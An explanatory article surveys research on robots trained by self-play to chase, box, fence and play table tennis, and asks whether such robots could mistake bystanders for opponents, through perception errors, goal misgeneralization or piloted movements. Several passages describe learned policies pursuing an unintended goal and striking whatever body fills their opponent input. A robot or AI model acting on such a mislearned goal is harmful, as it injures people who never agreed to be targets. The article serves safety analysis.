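# Do robots trained against opponents mistake people for opponents?

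## How robots are trained against opponents, and three ways a person could be struck

Competitive robots are machines that engineers build or train to beat an opponent at a physical contest, such as tag, laser tag, boxing or wrestling. Researchers like these contests partly because the difficulty rises automatically as the robot and the copy it trains against improve, and nobody has to define a good dodge in advance. But technicians, referees and spectators stand near many of these robots, which raises the question of whether a robot that has learned to go after an opponent might go after a person instead. No published experiment seems to have put such a robot in front of a bystander (a person nearby who is not taking part in the contest) and measured whom it went for. The answer therefore has to come from indirect evidence, starting with how the training works.

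### A robot that plays tag

MAX is a four-legged, 14-kilogram robot built by Tencent's robotics laboratory in Shenzhen. In *Lifelike Agility and Play in Quadrupedal Robots*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had two of them play a version of tag in a square 4.5 metres on a side, with hurdles to jump and a low pole to creep under. One robot, the chaser, wins as soon as it is less than 0.6 metres from the other, the evader. If the evader gets within 0.3 metres of a flag, the robots swap roles and the flag reappears somewhere else.

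MAX's policy determines where it goes. The policy is a learned function that turns what the robot senses into what it does, and its input is called the observation. For the part of the controller that plays the game, the observation includes the robot's current role, its own location, the flag's location, readings of its body and surroundings, and the other robot's position, orientation and velocity (the opponent input). The output is a direction and a speed, which two lower layers of the controller turn into leg movements. The lowest layer learned to move by imitating recordings of a Labrador retriever, and it receives no information about anything outside the robot's own body.

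Nobody writes the policy by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Formally, training looks for the policy π that maximizes the expected return

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In MAX's game almost every term is zero. At the end of an episode the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, and because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, this is a zero-sum game. For a chaser that makes its catch at step T, the whole sum shrinks to γ to the power T, so with γ below 1 a quick catch is worth more than a slow one. Nothing in that number describes what an opponent is. It records that a catch took place, and in training the only thing to catch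 was another MAX.

The opponent during training came from self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Han and colleagues saved a version of the policy every hour for about 40 hours and drew opponents from that store, favouring the ones the current policy had trouble beating. Each stored opponent's weight is (1 − P) raised to some power, where P is the current policy's chance of winning. Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues set the power to 2 in *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026), where they train simulated humanoids to play tag. An old version that the current policy beats half the time then has a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats nine times in ten has a weight of 0.01, so the harder opponent is drawn 25 times as often.

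OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* (2017) describes simulated wrestlers and ball players that, when trained against a single opponent, learned tactics that worked on that opponent and failed on new ones. Training against a stored pool of opponents fixed this. The opponents in such a pool vary in how they play, but the pool doesn't include anyone who isn't playing.

Self-play also produces rough movements that no one specified. OpenAI's wrestlers learned to tackle and duck, though by the end of training their reward depended only on winning. The humanoids in Hogg and colleagues' simulation get 5 points for a tag, lose 10 for falling or leaving the arena, and get a tiny bonus for closing the distance. A tag counts at half a metre, without contact, but they still learned to lunge and dive. The physical MAX robots tended to pounce at the moment of the catch. A reward for getting close was enough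 to produce movements that would hurt a person if they were the target.

All this training happens in simulation, where falls do no damage. Sim-to-real transfer means taking a policy trained in simulation and running it on a physical robot, and MAX did this without further training. Developers usually aid the transfer with domain randomization, which means training across many randomly varied versions of the simulated environment in the hope that the real world will behave like one more variation. For MAX, Han and colleagues varied the friction of the ground and the strength of the motors, and gave the robot random shoves. These changes varied the physics, but the game still consisted of two robots and a flag.

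A motion-capture system (cameras around the room) supplied the real robots' positions, and the team held the speed to 0.5 metres per second, the bottom of the training range, because anything faster was unsafe in so small a space. Hogg and colleagues have so far worked only in simulation. They list collisions at speed and the need to estimate the opponent's state from the robot's own sensors among the obstacles to moving to hardware. A robot that has to locate its opponent by itself can mistake something or someone else for it.

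### Three causes that look the same on video

Suppose a person steps into the square and MAX pounces on them. At least three quite different faults could cause this, and a recording would not show which one did.

One way is perceptual error, in which the sensing system identifies the person as the opponent. The policy then acts as it should, but on false information. *Learning Visuomotor Policy for Multi-Robot Laser Tag Game* (Li and Zhao, 2026) describes laser-tag robots in which the object detector could make this error. The detector sorts the robots in the camera image into two classes, "enemy" and "ally", and marks each one with a blurred spot. The policy steers using those spots and an estimate of depth. There is no class for people. If the detector classified a person as an "enemy", the robot would presumably aim at them, and the mistake would be visible in the detector's output.

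A robot can also sense correctly but have learned the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralization, a policy stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. This can happen when both goals called for nearly the same behaviour during training, so that the reward did not favour either. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an agent that still avoids obstacles skilfully but navigates to the wrong place. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a toy game in which agents earned reward by opening boxes and needed one key per box. There were more boxes than keys in training. When the experimenters reversed this, the agent kept collecting keys long after it had enough. MAX's intended goal is to catch the other robot, but a goal such as "catch whatever else is moving"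 would have earned about the same reward in training, because the other robot was the only other thing moving in the square.

The third possibility is that the robot represents no target at all. It may be replaying a stored movement. MAX's lowest layer, for example, could reproduce a Labrador's jump with a person in the way, because it has no input in which a person could appear. The robot may also be under teleoperation, meaning that a human pilot controls it and the machine handles at most balance and joint control. In one test, a researcher drove a MAX by joystick against the trained one. If the joystick robot had run into somebody, self-play would not have been the cause. Finally, a robot may trip and land on a spectator without having selected the spectator as a target. Ngo and colleagues call it capability misgeneralization when a policy acts incompetently in a new setting.

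Throwing punches doesn't show that a robot is responding to an opponent. In the opening bout of Ultimate Robot Knock-out Legend (URKL), a league that the Shenzhen firm EngineAI launched in 2026, one robot lost its head, along with the sensors in it, and kept punching, Global Times reported. The robot may have been targeting its opponent, but it could equally have been running through punches, or its pilot could still have been able to see, and sensors in the torso may have helped. Part of the league's selection process involves no opponent. Under URKL's *Competition Rules* (2026), the second review of the online qualifying stage awards up to 20 of 95 points for how closely the robot's joint positions and speeds match official boxing recordings, and a policy can score well on that without any opponent input.

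| Cause | What the robot's logs would show | What a repeat of the scene would show |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual error | The person's position sits in the opponent input, or the detector labels the person "enemy" | Correcting the label or the coordinates by hand turns the robot away from the person |
| Goal misgeneralization | The sensing system reports the person correctly, and no pilot's command or stored movement explains the motion | With every label correct, the robot still steers skilfully to the person and follows when they move |
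| No target represented | A pilot's command, the start of a stored movement or a loss of balance comes just before the blow | A replayed movement runs the same with the person gone; a piloted robot goes wherever the pilot sends it |

The logs are better evidence than the footage, because a pilot can make a robot follow a moving person just as closely as an autonomous robot would. Pursuit by itself therefore proves little about training. The table is also hard to apply when a single network turns camera pixels directly into motor commands, because the network has no label that anyone could inspect and "the robot saw the person correctly" has no obvious meaning. An experimenter would have to put an opponent and a person in plain view together and change one thing at a time, such as shape, clothing or movement, to find out what makes the robot move toward one or the other.

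Current designs may spare researchers some of that trouble. Li and Zhao compared networks given raw colour images with networks given detector labels and depth. In the real-world test, no raw-image network scored above 7.8 for hits, while the best network with labels and depth scored 31.0. If that holds more widely, the robots that aim best will also have labels that researchers can check.

It matters which cause is at work, because a fix for one can fail to fix another. A better detector is the natural fix for perceptual error, but it won't correct a learned goal of hitting targets that include people, and could conceivably make matters worse. Ngo and colleagues make the general point that if a system plans ahead toward the wrong goal, improving its predictions makes it better at reaching that goal. If a pilot is aiming the punches, retraining the policy against a wider range of opponents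 won't change whom the robot hits.

### Who controls the fighting robots of 2026

Humanoid fighting became an official event in August 2026, at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, after a year as a side event. Robots fought three two-minute rounds in weight classes of 40, 58 and 80 kilograms. Accounts differ on how much autonomy the rules required. Global Times' preview, *The 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games to start in Beijing in August*, relayed a report that all track and competitive events had to be fully autonomous, except the 100 metres and the 400-metre hurdles. But Zhao Chengwei, the fighting event's technical delegate, told Beijing Daily (*世界人形机器人运动会｜机器人自由搏击高度还原真人规则*, 2026) that teams could choose wireless remote control, semi-autonomous control or full autonomy. Motion-capture suits, which let a robot copy its pilot's punches, were new that year.

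The delegate's account is more credible, and it fits what reporters saw at ringside. Global Times (2026) interviewed an operator from Peking University, himself a boxer, about judging distance and timing for his robot. It also quoted Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute as saying that truly autonomous fighting was still some way off. The programme did include some bouts without pilots. Another preview, BTime's *【机器人运动会赛前探营】自由搏击晋升正式项目，倒地超时直接KO* (2026), announced matches in which robots would identify the opponent with their own vision and attack without human intervention. Those bouts would be the ones to study for perceptual error, but neither Beijing Daily nor Global Times gives a count of them.

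URKL's rulebook is just as permissive. It allows any control method in the knockout stage, including remote control, teleoperation and autonomous policies, and schedules the finals for December 2026 to January 2027. It also gives people a regular reason to stand in front of a fighting robot. When a robot goes down and the referee suspends the bout, its team may enter the cage with a toolbox to repair it. The other team may not operate its robot in the meantime. A pilot can comply by putting the controller down, but if the robot is autonomous, somebody has to switch the policy off or hold it back.

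Elsewhere, people usually control the robots. At an event that the company Robot Entertainment Kombat (REK) held in San Francisco on 20 November, people chose the robots' movements and the direction and timing of their blows, while AI-assisted software kept the robots upright, according to Chip.pl's *Roboty okładają się pięściami i ostrzami na ringu. Ludzie tylko trzymali kontroler* (2026). A person also controlled the robots in REK's September bouts against a man, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Human vs. Robot' cage match was a hit* (2026). People controlled the robots in Singapore's first humanoid boxing tournament as well, according to Fakti.bg's *First boxing tournament with humanoid robots in Singapore*. So in most of the footage that alarms people, a person picked the robots' targets.

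Fully autonomous boxing exists in research. *RoboStriker* (2026) treats it as a two-player zero-sum game and trains for it with a form of self-play. *HoloBoxing* (2026) pitted six trained policies, including RoboStriker's, against each other in 150 bouts under identical conditions. A policy trained for seven minutes on a single graphics processor came second, behind a version of itself that had trained longer. Because training can take so little computing power, a lack of it is unlikely to keep autonomous fighters out of leagues whose rules already allow them.

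## How a fighting or chasing robot represents its opponent

The league in *HoloBoxing* took place entirely in simulation. Of its entrants, only RoboStriker appears to have boxed on physical robots as well, so it is the best case for studying what information a fighting robot receives about its opponent. RoboStriker receives twelve numbers, none of which describes what the opponent's body looks like. Whether it could mistake a person for its opponent therefore depends mostly on the equipment that supplies those numbers.

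### Twelve numbers for an opponent

The August 2026 version of *RoboStriker*, by Kangning Yin and colleagues, describes a boxing policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorized joints. Training starts without an opponent. The team recorded professional boxers in motion-capture suits as they punched, guarded and moved around. It then fitted the recordings to the G1's proportions and mirrored them left to right, which gave about 30 minutes of movement. A policy called the motion tracker learned to copy these recordings. At every step it receives the robot's state, the next three poses to copy and its previous output, and returns a target angle for each joint.

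The team then compressed these movements into a simpler set of controls. An encoder network turns the tracker's input into 32 numbers, called a latent code. A decoder network takes the code, along with the robot's readings of its own joints and rotation, and reproduces the joint targets that the tracker would have produced. The team scaled every code to length 1, so all codes lie on a sphere. In later stages of training, the robot picks a point on that sphere instead of 29 separate joint angles, and it falls much less while it experiments. Another network learned which codes normally follow from the robot's current movement.

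Only after this does the opponent appear. Fifty times a second, the controller computes a new code

z = normalize(z₀ + Δz)

where z₀ is the default code for the robot's current movement and Δz is a correction. The correction depends on the opponent input, and no other part of the controller receives that input. With Δz at zero, the robot would presumably go on making boxing movements aimed at nobody.

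An appendix to the first version of *RoboStriker*, from early 2026, gives the opponent input exactly. For each of the robot's own fists it contains

a = R⁻¹(own fist − opponent's torso)

and for each of the opponent's fists

d = R⁻¹(opponent's fist − own torso).

The terms in brackets are positions in the room. R⁻¹ rotates the result to line up with the robot's body, so an opponent straight ahead produces the same numbers whichever way the robot is facing. There are four such vectors, each with three coordinates. The opponent's torso appears as a single point with no height, shape or colour.

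The planner in *HoloBoxing* receives 63 numbers describing the robot's own body and 15 describing the opponent's position. In the training stage that teaches the planner to copy recorded boxing, withholding those 15 numbers raised the prediction error by only 3%, so a robot can evidently produce much of what looks like boxing with very little information about its opponent. The reinforcement learning that follows probably gives the opponent's position more influence.

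### A first opponent that only stands there

RoboStriker's first opponent only holds a standing pose. The early version of the paper calls it a "passive sandbag". The robot earns reward for facing it, walking toward it, driving a fist toward it and landing a punch. Landing a punch has a weight of 50, compared with 1.2 for facing the opponent. A punch counts as landed when contact force registers on both the opponent's torso and the robot's wrist while the fist is moving fast enough relative to the robot's body. Yin and colleagues included the speed condition because simpler contact rewards often lead to pushing and leaning.

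The robots then train by self-play, with the same input about the opponent as before. Each robot trains one network to find the best response to the other robot's boxing, and another to copy its own earlier choices, drawn from a store of up to a million. It mixes the two in a bout, so its opponent faces old tactics as well as the latest ones. The reward now also includes the force on the opponent's torso minus the force on the robot's own, and a penalty for taking a punch.

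Yin and colleagues ran 20 rounds of 4,096 simulated bouts for each pairing. A robot lost if it was the first to touch the ground with anything but its feet. RoboStriker won 76.2% of its bouts against a version that had always trained against the latest opponent, and 68.5% against one that had trained against randomly chosen past opponents. It won 100% against a policy that had learned through self-play to control the 29 joints directly.

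The policy that stopped training after the warm-up, where it faced only a standing target, lost more than 95% of its bouts against the full RoboStriker. Against the same moving opponent, it landed 21% of its punches and the full version landed 68.5%. It was still proficient at striking passive targets, so not fighting wouldn't necessarily keep a bystander safe. If a motionless person's position filled the opponent input, the input values would look more like those from the warm-up, when the policy was rewarded for hitting, than those from a match.

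### Two robots in a motion-capture room

For the physical test, the team put two G1s in a room with a motion-capture system that located markers on each robot's pelvis 100 times a second. Each robot's onboard processor ran the policy and combined the pelvis positions with the robot's own joint readings to work out where its fists were relative to the other robot's torso. The robots started in a stiff standing pose, then exchanged punches and stayed stable. Yin and colleagues give no win or hit counts for the physical robots, so all the percentages above come from simulation.

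Markers on a pelvis don't show where the opponent's fists are, and the paper doesn't explain how the robots obtained that half of the input. They may have shared their joint readings through the software that coordinated them. If so, each robot received part of its opponent input from the opponent itself, and a person could not easily have replaced that opponent because a person has no joint readings to send.

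To prepare for the transfer, the team randomized the contact properties of surfaces, small offsets in the joints and the torso's centre of mass, and shoved the robot at intervals. The shoves train the robot to keep its balance and carry on. The boxing controller receives no contact readings, so a person stumbling into the robot would probably have the same effect as another shove. As with MAX, the randomization varied only the physics, and the opponent was always another G1.

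### A reward that mentions no kind of body

In September 2026, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, described another simulated boxing environment, for a G1 with 23 joints. Their robots copy no recorded movements and have to find useful ones through play. Each robot starts a bout with 100,000 hit points and loses some whenever a punch lands on its head or torso. These are the main reward terms:

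| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Facing | How directly the torso and pelvis point toward the opponent | 0.03 |
| Approach | How much closer the robot has come since the last step (zero within 1 metre) | 3 |
| Punch | Share of the opponent's hit points drained, minus the share lost | 125 |
| Win or loss | Whose hit points run out first, or who has more left at the end | +30 or −30 |

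The damage from a punch is 150v², where v is the speed, capped at 12 metres per second, at which the glove closes on the struck surface. A torso punch at 10 metres per second therefore takes 15,000 points, or 15% of the total, and earns 125 × 0.15 = 18.75. A head punch at the same speed does 1.5 times as much damage and earns about 28.

These reward terms depend on where the opponent is, which part of it the glove hits and how fast. None depends on whether the opponent is a robot or a human, or whether it agreed to fight. As in MAX's game, the opponent was the only other body present, so a penalty for hitting anyone else would never have applied. The closest the reward comes to describing a target is the bonus for hitting the head, which a person also has.

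The opponent input is much larger than RoboStriker's. It contains 103 numbers on the opponent's position and movement, including the angle and speed of each joint and the last command to each motor. A simulator supplies all of these directly. With physical robots, the opponent would have to transmit them, or the robot would have to estimate them by observing the opponent. An estimator that fitted a G1's skeleton to any upright figure could produce plausible joint angles for a person.

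Only a high-level policy receives these numbers. Every ten steps, or a third of a second, it selects one of six skills, such as walking, guarding or punching. A low-level policy then carries out the skill without any information about the opponent. So if somebody stepped between the robots just after a punch began, the high-level policy could not select a different skill for up to a third of a second, whatever the sensors detected. Rho and colleagues showed how separate the two levels are by having people take over from the high-level policy and steer the G1 through a maze with the same skills.

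### What a policy without classes can get wrong

A policy like RoboStriker's acts on whatever fills the opponent input. It doesn't classify what is in front of the robot, so it can't misclassify anyone. Suppose the robot's right fist is 0.3 metres in front of it and the opponent's torso is 1 metre in front. The forward part of the vector from the torso to the fist is then 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7. If a person standing at that distance supplied the position instead, this value would be the same, and with the other numbers unchanged the robot would choose its punch in the same way.

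The league in *HoloBoxing* shows a milder form of this. RoboStriker entered with unchanged weights and faced opponents from other developers. Over 50 bouts it landed 337 scoring punches and took 29. It had no way to recognize these opponents and did not need one. They all had the G1's body, so the league did not test a target of a different shape.

For a policy with a single opponent input and no other information about bodies, "hit the opponent" and "hit whatever body the sensors report as the opponent" call for the same action on every possible input, so goal misgeneralization about whom to hit cannot arise inside the policy. Retraining it on the same twelve numbers could not teach it to spare people, since none of those numbers distinguishes people from opponents. Any mistake about identity has to happen earlier, in the module that fills the input.

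A robot can also hit a person without mistaking them for its opponent. If an unmarked person walks between two RoboStriker robots, none of the twelve numbers changes, so each robot would keep punching at the other's torso and hit the person in between. In a motion-capture room, this accident seems much likelier than mistaken identity. URKL's rules let a team enter the cage to repair a fallen robot, which would put a technician in the same position, leaning over the torso that the other robot's input points to. If the other robot were autonomous and still running, it would punch toward the technician even with perfectly accurate sensing.

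### Where a person could get into the input

There seems to be no published case of a fighting robot's sensing system mistaking a person for the opponent. Any explanation of how it could happen must therefore be inferred from how the system's parts work, and the mistake is much more likely in some parts than in others.

A robot that tracks its opponent by motion capture could mistake a person for it only if the person was carrying markers. A technician might take the marker plate off the opposing robot and walk away with it while the system was running, or the software might lose track of two sets of markers, one of them worn by a person, and swap their labels.

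Robots outside the laboratory won't always have this protection. *Reflex* (2026) describes a G1 that uses its own cameras to catch thrown boxes that carry no markers. The robot caught 65% of throws from 2.5 metres and 40% from 5 metres. According to the paper, recent humanoids that punched away a ball or caught a basketball relied on motion capture or reflective objects. The pilotless bouts announced for Beijing in August were also supposed to rely on the robots' own vision, which means a detector would have to find the opponent.

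*Learning Agile Humanoid Dodgeball with Onboard Monocular Vision* (2026) uses a detector to supply the robot's input. The detector draws bounding boxes, or rectangles, around the ball in images from a G1's single camera. An estimator uses the recent boxes to work out where the ball is and whether it is about to hit the robot. Training used no images, because the simulator calculated by geometry where each box would be. In controlled single throws, the physical robot avoided the ball and stayed upright more than 85% of the time. Everything the system has learned about what a ball looks like is in the detector, so a boxing robot built this way would depend on correct labels, just as the laser-tag robots do.

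A tracker then has to link detections across video frames. In humanoid soccer, developers often use a Kalman filter for this, which predicts where an object should be and carries the estimate through frames in which the detector misses it. If the opponent passes behind a referee, the filter will predict a position nearby, and a tracker that matches detections by position alone could then start following the referee as the opponent. A stricter tracker would also check the class or appearance of each detection, but that helps only if the detector gets those right.

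A policy with room for only one opponent in its input needs a rule for choosing which body that is, even when it has located every body correctly. In *Vision-Based Dribbling for Humanoid Soccer via Privileged Representation Learning*, Maiorana, Spagnoli and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated soccer robot whose opponent input describes the nearest moving obstacle. A referee who stepped forward would fit that description. This is desirable for a robot that dribbles around obstacles, since it should go around the referee too. If engineers used the same rule for a boxing robot, it would target the referee even if it had detected everyone correctly.

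Delay seems less of a worry. The median lag from camera to control in *Reflex* was 69 milliseconds, during which a person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves about 10 centimetres. Longer interruptions could matter more, because if the software kept the opponent's last known position when the signal dropped out, the robot would keep punching at a spot where somebody else might now be standing.

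### When the policy has to find the opponent in an image

A policy that works from camera images isn't given the opponent's position, so it must learn which part of the image shows the opponent. Robot soccer researchers have tried both this design and one that supplies the position directly. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained miniature humanoids to play one against one. Equipment outside the robots supplied the positions and velocities of the ball and the opponent. In the version published in 2024, Haarnoja and colleagues report that the robots learned to anticipate the ball's movement and block shots.

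A follow-up project did without the outside equipment. In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for a robot 51 centimetres tall. The policy receives readings of the robot's own body and the image from a camera in its head, reduced to 40 by 30 pixels. For the training images, the team built four computer models of the empty pitch with different lighting and furniture, each from 250 to 300 photographs, and the simulator drew the ball and the other robot on top. Because the models were static, the ball and the other robot were the only other things that moved.

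During training, only the critic, a network that helps to evaluate the policy's choices and does not run on the physical robot, received the opponent's true position. The policy had to learn from reward alone which pixels mattered. Tirumala and colleagues then froze the policy and trained small readouts to predict positions from its internal activity. The ball readout was accurate even after the ball left the camera's view. The opponent readout was less accurate but clearly tracked the other robot.

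The physical robot also turned its head to follow moving balls in a range of colours and sizes. Training had varied the ball's colour, radius and weight by up to 20% in either direction, partly for this purpose. A broad category is useful for recognising balls, but an equally broad category of opponent could include people. Nobody seems to have measured how broad that category is. Researchers could use the readouts to test this, even in a network without labels, by putting a person on the pitch and checking whether the opponent's predicted position moves to them.

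A person who steps in front of such a robot always changes its input, which is the main difference from RoboStriker. That could be an advantage, since a policy can only avoid people if its input contains some trace of them. But this policy was trained without people, so it might treat them as furniture or as the other player. Mistaking a person for the other player would probably make a soccer robot shield the ball or walk around them, while a boxing robot would throw punches.

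Robots working from images also scored fewer penalties on a real soccer pitch. The camera-based policy walked as fast as one that received exact positions, and in simulation it scored 86% of its penalties, compared with 82% for the other policy. On the physical pitch it scored 40%, compared with 58%. With 20 attempts the gap is uncertain, but it fits Li and Zhao's finding that laser-tag robots scored more hits when a detector processed the camera images before they reached the policy.

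At least one newer soccer robot uses a detector again. In *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) used the Booster T1, a 30-kilogram humanoid. Its detection software converts camera images into positions on an overhead map of the pitch 25 times a second, and the policy receives the ball's position from that map instead of receiving the pixels.

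Maiorana and colleagues object that developers optimize such detectors separately from the policy, so the output may lack information the policy needs. As a compromise, their dribbling robot's policy first learned with a code of 64 numbers computed from the true positions of the ball and the nearest moving obstacle. A second network then learned to produce the same code from depth images, which record distance but not colour. Extra outputs convert the code back into positions, so an engineer can check where the system places the opponent.

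In the check, the estimated position of the ball was off by 5 to 8 centimetres, but that of the obstacle was off by 1.26 metres. The simulated robot completed its dribble in 96% of trials with a stationary obstacle and in 46% with one that chased the ball, and it hit the chasing obstacle in 68% of trials. Maiorana and colleagues attribute the difference more to the difficulty of control than to perception, because the position error was the same in both conditions. That seems to understate the role of perception, since an error that might be harmless near a stationary obstacle could cause a collision with one that is closing in. An error this large would be even worse for a boxing robot. RoboStriker's developers count 0.5 to 1.2 metres as effective striking distance, so a referee beside the opponent could be closer to the estimated position than the opponent is.

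## What happened when competing robots met people

Some robots that learned to compete in simulation have gone on to chase people, fence with them and beat them at table tennis. What they learned against simulated opponents carried over to people, as their developers wanted. However, the people they faced had all agreed to be the opponent. Umpires officiated at some of the table-tennis matches, but no experiment tested how a robot would respond to a bystander or made it choose between two bodies. The experiments do show how little a developer has to change to put a person in the opponent's place, in one case only a single camera setting.

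### A pursuit robot with a setting for people

At UC Berkeley, Bajcsy, Loquercio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Vision-based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies*, trained a policy that lets a four-legged Unitree A1 chase an evader using only the sensors it carries. At each step of a simulated chase, the pursuer's reward was

r = −d²

where d is its distance from the evader. It therefore lost 16 points per step at 4 metres and only 4 points at 2 metres. It got a bonus for a capture, which required d² to be 0.8 or less, or a distance of about 0.9 metres. Unlike MAX's chaser, this pursuer did better with every step it gained. The reward depends on nothing about the evader except where it is.

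The simulated evader could turn and roll forward but not step sideways, which engineers call a unicycle model. Its top speed was 2.5 metres per second and the pursuer's was 3. Each chase lasted up to 20 seconds on an endless plane and began with the evader 2 to 6 metres from the pursuer and facing away from it.

Reinforcement learning on the robot's noisy estimates of the evader's position never produced a policy better than chance, so Bajcsy and colleagues split the training into two stages. They first trained a teacher policy that received the evader's true position and its future path, which is available only in simulation. An encoder compressed that path into eight numbers. They then trained a student policy, which runs on the physical robot, to estimate the same eight numbers from the evader's recent estimated positions and the robot's own recent commands, and to copy the teacher's actions.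 The resulting pursuer headed for where the evader was going to be, while a pursuer that received only the evader's current position trailed behind it.

The team trained pursuers against three kinds of evader. One picked a random speed and turning rate every one to three seconds. Another had learned to escape from a trained pursuer. The third followed the mathematically optimal escape strategy for a game in which each side knows exactly where the other is. The team tested the pursuers against an unfamiliar evader that weaved along at full speed. After adjusting on five minutes of data, the pursuer trained on random movement captured it three times as often as before. The pursuer trained against the learned evader started well but needed more data to improve, and the one trained against the optimal evader failed to adapt.

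Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that broad coverage helps a pursuer adapt more than specialization does. That is useful when a robot's opponents are people, but it is a drawback if a bystander gets into the opponent input, because the pursuer that copes best with unfamiliar movement would presumably also be best at following the bystander.

The team then ran the policies on the physical robot without further training and had a person run away from it. When the person started outside the camera's view, the robot turned until it found them, then galloped toward where they were heading. The person could escape by leaving its view again. The policies trained on random movement and against the learned evader behaved similarly, while the one trained against the optimal evader took long detours.

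The pursuer trained on random movement also chased another four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1 that a person steered. Its strategic behaviour was clearer against the Go1 than when it chased a person. Bajcsy and colleagues attribute this to the Go1 moving more like the simulated unicycle. They give no capture counts for the physical chases, so the comparison rests on their observations. The policy had never encountered a person in training, but it still chased one with some skill.

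An off-the-shelf detector in the robot's camera located the evader. To make the robot chase the Go1 instead of a person, the team changed the detector's class from PERSON to ANIMAL and left the policy unchanged. ANIMAL was a makeshift choice, and the detector made more mistakes with it because the Go1 doesn't look much like a real dog. RoboStriker's design had already suggested that this sort of policy will go after whatever fills its opponent input. The Berkeley chases are direct evidence of this, at least for pursuit.

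The danger to a bystander depends on the setting. With ANIMAL selected, the robot would chase a person only if the detector mistook the person for an animal. It could still run into somebody on its way to the evader, because the policy receives no information about obstacles. With PERSON selected, any bystander is a valid target, so the robot could abandon the player and chase a spectator even if every component worked as designed.

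Bajcsy and colleagues assumed that only one evader would be present, so their system doesn't keep track of who is who. The values they list allow a rough calculation of how a second person might affect it. The system estimates the evader's position with a Kalman filter. Once the filter has settled, each new detection moves the estimate about a fifth of the way toward the newly reported position. Suppose the detector loses the evader and starts reporting a bystander 3 metres to one side. At five updates a second, the estimate would move about 2 metres toward the bystander within a second. The robot would spend that second chasing a spot where nobody was standing, and would then chase the bystander. No one seems to have run this test, although it would need only the same robot and a second person.

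### A fencing robot that follows a bat

In *Motivating Physical Activity via Competitive Human-Robot Interaction*, Yang, Habibi and colleagues (2022) developed a robot fencer that located only the bat in the person's hand, whereas the Berkeley robot located a whole person. The fencer is a PR2, a two-armed research robot with roughly the build of an adult.

A spherical target area lies between the human player and the robot. The player attacks it and the robot defends it. The player earns a point for every hundredth of a second that their bat is inside the area without touching the robot's bat, and loses 10 points if the bats touch there. Another rule discourages the robot from keeping its own bat in the area for more than two seconds. A game lasts 20 seconds and is zero-sum, so the robot tries to keep the player's score down.

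In simulation, two PR2s played both roles. They first learned the basic movements with an extra reward for exploring, then trained on the game score alone against randomly chosen earlier versions of each other. Yang and colleagues repeated the second phase six times from the same starting point and kept the three defenders whose styles differed most. All of this ran on one desktop computer with a single graphics card.

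The policy received the position, orientation and velocity of the two bats, plus the time. In simulation the opposing bat belonged to another PR2. In the laboratory a person held it, and a tracker from an HTC Vive virtual-reality system tracked it. The policy received no information about the player's head, arms or torso. Players had to keep their feet planted, and the team limited the output of the robot's arm controller to prevent injuries.

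Sixteen people played five games against each of four learned policies. They did not improve significantly over the five games against any policy. Their peak heart rate was above its resting level in more than 99% of games. In a second study, ten people played ten games against one of the learned policies and ten against a hand-written rule, which kept the robot's bat between the target area and the nearest point on the player's bat.

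Players averaged 349 points against the learned policy and 384 against the hand-written rule. Without penalties, an unblocked player could score 349 points in about three and a half seconds, so the robot defended well for most of a game. Players also improved more slowly against the learned policy, by about 16 points per game compared with 30. A defence learned against another robot therefore worked against people. But the rule did nearly as well on average with no training, so a robot can act against a person without self-play.

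In this game, the opponent is whoever holds the tracked bat, so a spectator who picked it up would become the opponent without any error of perception. If a spectator leaned into the target area with empty hands, they would not appear in the robot's input, and the robot might hit them while reaching for the bat. The only protection Yang and colleagues describe for that case is the limit on the arm controller.

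### Table tennis, where the best shot goes somewhere else

A robot does well in boxing and tag by closing in on its opponent, whereas in table tennis it usually does well by hitting the ball to where the opponent isn't. In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 humanoid for table tennis in three stages. The robot first learned to return simulated balls to a chosen spot. It then practised in rallies against an earlier version of itself, with the spots still chosen at random. Finally, the team froze these skills and used self-play to train a separate policy that decides where to aim.

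Only this last policy receives the opponent's position, as two numbers. Another 19 numbers give the ball's recent positions, the robot's own position and its previous target. For each shot, the policy picks one of nine regions on the far side of the table. It gets +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one, with small bonuses for legal returns and, early in training, for hitting the chosen region.

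No part of that reward concerns the opponent's location, but when the team moved the simulated opponent to one side and changed nothing else, the policy shifted its shots toward the other side. It also won 73% of points in simulation against a rule that always aimed at the region farthest from the opponent. The harm from mistaking someone for an opponent therefore depends heavily on the game. For example, a table-tennis robot that mistook the umpire for its opponent would probably just play a poor shot.

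For matches against a person, Dong and colleagues used the same policy but replaced the simulated opponent's position with the player's, measured by motion capture. The robot beat one recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. These scores don't show how much the player's position mattered, because the researchers tested the effect of moving the opponent only in simulation. A robot that reliably returned every ball to the middle of the table might also have won. One limitation Dong and colleagues list is that the position input doesn't include the opponent's identity.

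Sony AI's robot Ace beat professionals with even less information about the player. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists matches against eight professionals between February and April 2026. Ace won at least one match against seven of them, including the Olympic silver medallist Miu Hirano. Its policies had learned in simulation, from practice shots based on recorded human play instead of games against a copy of Ace. Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* page describes twelve high-speed sensors that follow the ball and its spin, and mentions none that follow the player.

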